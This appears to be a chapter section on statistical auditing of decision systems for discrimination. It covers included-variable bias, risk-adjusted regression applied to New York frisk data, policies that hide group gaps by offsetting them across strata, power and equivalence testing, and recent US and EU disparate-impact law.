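Adding controls reduces the risk of omitting a relevant factor, but it can hide a disparity that the audit should find. This problem, called included-variable bias, occurs when the auditor controls for a feature that has no legitimate bearing on the decision or that discrimination has shaped.

In the following diagram of a lending decision, each arrow stands for a direct influence.

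```
group  →  district  →  decision  ←  ability to repay
```

Because of past segregation, 60% of group 0 but only 20% of group 1 live in a certain district. Ability to repay is the same in both groups and unrelated to district. Among applicants who are equally able to repay, the lender approves 50% of those from the district and 90% of the others. It therefore approves 66% of group 0 (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9) and 82% of group 1 (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9).

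The gap between groups is 16 points when the audit controls only for ability to repay, and zero when it also controls for district. Both results are correct. The first shows that equally reliable applicants fare differently across groups, and the second shows that the lender does not use group membership beyond what the district reveals. An auditor who reports only the second would miss that the lender penalises people for an address that has nothing to do with repayment.

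Length of credit history is a harder case because it may help to predict repayment but may also reflect past discrimination. If banks used to refuse group 0 more often, its members have shorter histories today, and controlling for length of history hides the effect of those refusals on current decisions. Controlling for it can also create a false gap. If banks demanded more of group 0 before granting a first loan, its members with long histories are more reliable than members of group 1 with equally long ones. A model that measures reliability well will then score those members of group 0 higher and appear to favour them.

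In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered a company that promoted only employees with a high-school degree, which fewer Black than white employees had and which had little to do with job performance. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues turn the case into a small model in *Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*. An employee with a degree has a chance of promotion equal to their experience, measured from 0 to 1, and an employee without a degree has no chance.

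If 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have a degree, the gap between the two groups is zero when experience and degree are both held fixed, but averages 20 points when only experience is. The 20 points are the product of average experience (0.5) and the difference in the shares with a degree (0.4).

### Controlling for risk alone

Few features are as irrelevant as the district in the lending example. Jung and colleagues point out that almost every recorded variable is at least weakly informative about a person's qualifications, so an auditor can't sort the variables into relevant and irrelevant. Their solution, risk-adjusted regression, has three steps.

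1. Use all the recorded variables to estimate each person's risk, meaning the probability of the outcome that the decision is supposed to depend on.
2. Compare decisions between groups with only this estimated risk held fixed.
3. Calculate how much the result could change if the risk estimates are wrong.

A variable then counts only to the extent that it predicts the outcome. In the lending example, the district would not count because it does not predict repayment. The test changes from Ŷ ⊥ A | all features to Ŷ ⊥ A | risk.

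An earlier version of this work, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), applies the method to 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011. Officers may frisk someone they have stopped (pat down their outer clothing) if they suspect a weapon, so risk here is the probability that the person has one. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people.

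The table compares the odds of a frisk with those for white pedestrians. The odds are the probability of a frisk divided by the probability of no frisk.

| Held fixed | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About 1.7 times | About 1.7 times |
| All recorded circumstances | About 1.2 times | About 1.2 times |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 times | 1.9 times |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 times | 1.6 times |

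Using the full set of controls removes most of the disparity, while controlling for risk makes it larger than the raw figure. It grows because the white people officers stopped were more likely to carry a weapon (an estimated 2.7%, against 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic people). The full set included circumstances such as "furtive movements", which correlate with race but hardly predict weapons.

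To check the method, the researchers simulated frisks whose probability did not depend on race once the recorded circumstances were fixed. A regression that controlled for all these circumstances correctly found no direct use of race. But the simulated officers responded to circumstances that had little to do with weapons, so at equal risk the odds of being frisked were 1.6 times higher for Black pedestrians and 1.7 times higher for Hispanic pedestrians. Risk-adjusted regression recovered these values almost exactly.

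The risk estimates may be wrong because the records show whether someone had a weapon only if an officer frisked them, and because officers may have noticed signs of danger that they did not write down. The researchers therefore added a hypothetical hidden factor that could multiply both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon by up to three, and that could be more common in one group. Black and Hispanic pedestrians still had higher odds of a frisk at equal risk.

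They chose the limit of three by deleting 20 recorded circumstances from the simulated data and repeating the analysis. The resulting range easily covered the true disparity, so a hidden factor would have to matter more than those 20 variables together to overturn the result. The later version uses a simpler limit, the average absolute difference between true and estimated risk. It also requires the average true risk among frisked people in each group to match the share who had weapons.

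The method depends on choosing the right outcome. If police have legitimate reasons to frisk people other than weapons, comparing people who are equally likely to carry one is the wrong comparison, so the researchers also controlled for location. In the hospital example, cost was the wrong outcome to control for. Estimated risk is also a proxy for true risk, and its errors can create false gaps between groups.

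A single average can also hide a disparity that changes direction across risk levels. Officers frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people at low risk, but frisked Black people more often at high risk. Which group fares worse on average therefore depends on how the analyst weights the risk levels.

### Dependence that a system conceals

Gaps in opposite directions can cancel by coincidence or as a result of optimisation. In *Masking Causality and Conditional Dependence*, Yang, Xiao and Mazaheri (2026) study a decision-maker who must keep the average gap between groups at zero after controlling for permitted factors. They prove that the policy with the highest reward under this rule will almost always treat the groups differently within strata, with gaps that offset each other. A developer can produce such a policy without intending to deceive, for example by maximising profit and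 tuning the model until the adjusted gap is zero.

In one of their examples, a university wants to admit students who will graduate. Its two departments attract different mixes of the two groups.

| Department and group | Share of applicants | Would graduate | University admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 0, group 0 | 1/15 | 50% | 50% |
| Department 0, group 1 | 9/15 | 50% | 0% |
| Department 1, group 0 | 4/15 | 25% | 0% |
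| Department 1, group 1 | 1/15 | 100% | 100% |

Group 1 has a 50-point disadvantage in department 0, which receives two thirds of the applications, and a 100-point advantage in department 1, which receives the rest. The average difference, weighted by applications, is zero. Of the students admitted, 5/6 would graduate (the paper gives 1/20, which doesn't follow from its table). If the university treated both groups alike within each department, at most 1/2 of the admitted students would graduate.

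The GCM would detect this policy, because it also weights each gap by e(1 − e). That factor is 0.09 in department 0 and 0.16 in department 1, so the GCM's target is about 0.023. With 1,000 applicants, T would be around 3.2. But the GCM would miss a policy tuned to keep its average at zero. An auditor should therefore not rely on a single average, especially one that the developer knew about in advance.

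Yang and colleagues also simulated parole decisions using the COMPAS data. They compared a policy that openly used minority status with one that had to keep the average gap at zero, and recorded how many decisions an auditor needed to detect each. The auditor tested both the average gap and the gap in each stratum. Detecting the second policy took more than twice as many decisions as detecting the first, and the difference grew with the number of strata.

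Tests by stratum are weak because each uses only a fraction of the data. With 2,000 people, two equally large groups and a selection rate of about 50%, the overall gap in selection rates has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If the people are split evenly into 20 strata, the gap in each stratum has a standard error of 10 points. After a correction for 20 tests, a gap in a single stratum has to reach about 30 points to be significant.

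These policies are simulated, so they are not evidence that deployed systems conceal dependence in this way. They do support Yang and colleagues' conclusion that a regulator should, where possible, examine the decision rule itself instead of only averages of its outputs.

Ferrara describes one way to do this. The auditor uses Shapley values, a standard method, to calculate how much each input contributed to the score for each decision, then trains a classifier to predict the protected attribute from these contributions alone. If the classifier does better than chance, the contributions differ between groups, even if the final scores do not. But this check has no controls. In the original hiring table, skill would contribute more to the average score in group 1, so the classifier would beat chance even though the model treats equally skilled candidates alike.

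### Checking the test before reading the result

The auditor should choose and justify the controls before running the test, because anyone who tries several sets can pick the one that gives the answer they want. For each control, the auditor can record whether it predicts the legitimate outcome, whether past discrimination could have shaped it, and how accurately the data measure it. If people disagree about a control, such as the district in the lending example, the auditor should commit to reporting the gap both with and without it.

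The auditor next checks the test for false alarms. As in the model-X approach, the auditor draws a new group label for each person using the estimated probability ê(Z) and leaves the outputs and controls unchanged, so the null hypothesis is true in the simulated data. The auditor then runs the complete test on these data, including the regressions, and repeats the whole process many times.

With 500 simulated datasets, a test whose true false alarm rate is 5% will usually reject in 3% to 7% of them. A rate of 12% would be a clear warning that the test rejects too often. A rate near 5% is less conclusive, because the simulation treats the estimated probabilities as correct. If the estimate is too smooth, the simulated labels will be easier to predict than the real ones, and the test will look more reliable than it is. It therefore helps to draw the labels from a more flexible model than the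 one the test uses.

The auditor can use the same simulated data to estimate the test's power by adding a fixed number of points to the score of everyone with a simulated label of 1, then counting how often the test rejects the null hypothesis. For a yes-or-no output, the auditor instead changes some of that group's rejections to acceptances. The next table applies this to the earlier GCM audit of 2,000 people, where the residual products had a standard deviation of 0.20, assuming that e(1 − e) averages 0.20 and the regressions are accurate.

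| Planted gap | Audits that detect it |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 15% |
| 5 points | 61% |
| 6.3 points | 80% |
| 10 points | 99% |

If a gap of 2 points would matter, this audit is too small, and a non-significant result would be almost no evidence that the gap is absent. Ferrara uses the term "no-power zone" for the range of disparities that an audit cannot detect with a given group's sample size. The auditor should also plant effects of other shapes, such as opposite gaps in two strata or a gap limited to a rare kind of applicant.

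If the data contain several records per person, as in the emotion audit, the simulated label has to be the same in all of a person's records, and the auditor has to keep those records together when splitting the data for training and testing. For the GCM, the auditor can add up each person's residual products and calculate the standard error from these sums.

An auditor who runs several tests also needs to correct for their number. If the auditor runs 20 independent tests, covering four attributes on each of five fair models, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 64%. Holm's method, which Yang and colleagues use for their strata, limits this probability to 5%. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. With p-values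 of 0.004, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so only the first two results are significant.

### Reporting the gap and what could explain it

In the audit of 2,000 people, T was 2.24 and the weighted average gap was 5 points. The standard error of the gap is about 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 9.4 points. The interval is more useful than "p = 0.025" because it shows that the data are consistent with both a trivial gap and a serious one.

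The interval also helps an auditor avoid overinterpreting the estimate. In an audit of this size, only estimates above 4.4 or below −4.4 points are significant. If the true gap is 2 points, every significant estimate will be more than twice the true gap or have the wrong sign.

The confidence interval covers only sampling error. The auditor can also calculate how strong a missing control would have to be to explain the gap. As with the certificate in the earlier hiring example, a hidden feature creates a false gap equal to the points it adds to the score times the difference in how common it is between the groups. A feature that adds 10 points would have to be 50 percentage points more common in group 1 to account for a 5-point gap. If no known qualification is that unevenly distributed among people with the same values of the controls, a missing control is an unlikely explanation.

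A similar calculation applies to measurement error. In the linear model with one noisy control W, random error can account for the entire remaining dependence if the reliability of W is

r* = corr(A, W) × corr(W, Ŷ) / corr(A, Ŷ),

and the auditor can compute all three correlations from the data. Suppose a skill test correlates at 0.30 with the attribute and at 0.50 with the output, while attribute and output correlate at 0.25. Then r* is 0.15/0.25 = 0.60. If a validation study puts the test's reliability at 0.85, random error explains only part of the result.

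If the correlation between attribute and output were 0.17 instead, r* would be 0.88. Random error in a test with a reliability of 0.85 would then be more than enough to explain the dependence, however small the p-value. The formula for r* assumes that the errors are unrelated to the attribute and the output, so it does not cover an encoder that measures one group less accurately.

### A non-significant result and a small effect

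A p-value above 0.05 means that the data do not rule out a gap of zero, but they may not rule out a large gap either. To show that a gap is small, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor first sets a margin within which a gap would not matter, such as 3 points in either direction, and then tests the null hypothesis that the true gap lies outside it.

The usual method runs two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin, each at the 5% level. Both reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies completely inside the margin. The table shows three imaginary audits with a margin of 3 points and the same variability as above.

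| | First audit | Second audit | Third audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 400 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Estimated gap | 2.0 points | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| Standard error | 5.0 points | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| p-value for a gap of zero | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 90% confidence interval | −6.2 to 10.2 | −0.2 to 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.3 |
| Evidence that the gap is below 3 points | No | Yes | Yes |

The first audit has the highest p-value but is the least reassuring, because its data are compatible with a gap of 10 points. The third audit finds a significant gap but also shows that it is smaller than the margin. Even if the true gap were zero, an auditor would need about 9,500 people for an 80% chance of showing that the gap is smaller than a 3-point margin.

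The margin should reflect how much harm a gap of that size would do. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, object that the four-fifths rule, which auditors may be tempted to borrow, is not a legal rule. Because it is a ratio, it also permits gaps of very different sizes. If the favoured group's selection rate is 90%, the other group's rate can be up to 18 percentage points lower, but if it is 10%, the limit is 2 points.

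An equivalence test on the average gap does not rule out opposite gaps in different strata. To check for those, the auditor needs a separate interval for each stratum. The test also does not correct for a badly chosen control. If the audit controls for district, the lender in the earlier example would pass an equivalence test with any margin, given enough applicants.

### How the law affects the choice of controls

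US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, which call for different statistical controls. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination, including deliberately using an apparently neutral feature as a stand-in for race. The usual statistical evidence for it compares people who match on every recorded feature except the protected attribute and its obvious proxies. According to Jung and colleagues, a claim under the Constitution's equal protection clause typically also needs documents showing motive.

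Disparate impact concerns the effects of a policy, whatever its purpose. Jung and colleagues describe a three-part legal test. The plaintiff first shows that a policy disproportionately harms a protected group, and the overall gap is enough to show this. The defendant must then justify the policy by a legitimate goal, and a comparison at equal risk or equal qualification is relevant to that justification. Even a justified policy is unlawful if the plaintiff can show that a feasible alternative would do less harm. In the lending example, the zero gap within districts is evidence against disparate treatment, but the 16-point gap at equal ability to repay is evidence of disparate impact.

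Federal agencies have recently narrowed the second kind of claim. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which provides that the Act does not authorise disparate-impact liability. The rule cites a 2025 executive order that aims to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that a civil rights group has become the second plaintiff to sue to overturn the rule.

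KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) explains that the Department of Health and Human Services has also stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers recipients of federal funds. This change matters for audits of medical models. For hiring, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old guidelines.

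Agencies cannot repeal the statutes, though. The CFPB acknowledges in its own rule that the Supreme Court has recognised disparate-impact claims in employment, under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, and in housing, under the Fair Housing Act. A plurality of the Court did the same for the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Some states, including Illinois and California, have broader laws. The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September saying they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections.

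EU law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Under the Race Equality Directive (2000/43/EC), indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage. The criterion is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary means of achieving it. The directive does not require intent, and it lets member states accept statistical evidence.

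The 2015 case *CHEZ* resembles the lending example. A Bulgarian electricity company had mounted its meters out of reach, several metres above the ground, in a district where most residents were Roma. The company treated everyone in the district the same, so a comparison that controlled for district would have found no gap. The EU's Court of Justice held that the practice could amount to direct or indirect discrimination, depending on the company's reasons and on whether it had a less harmful way to prevent tampering. An auditor working under this law should therefore not control for a criterion merely because the model uses it, because the dispute may be about whether that criterion is justified.
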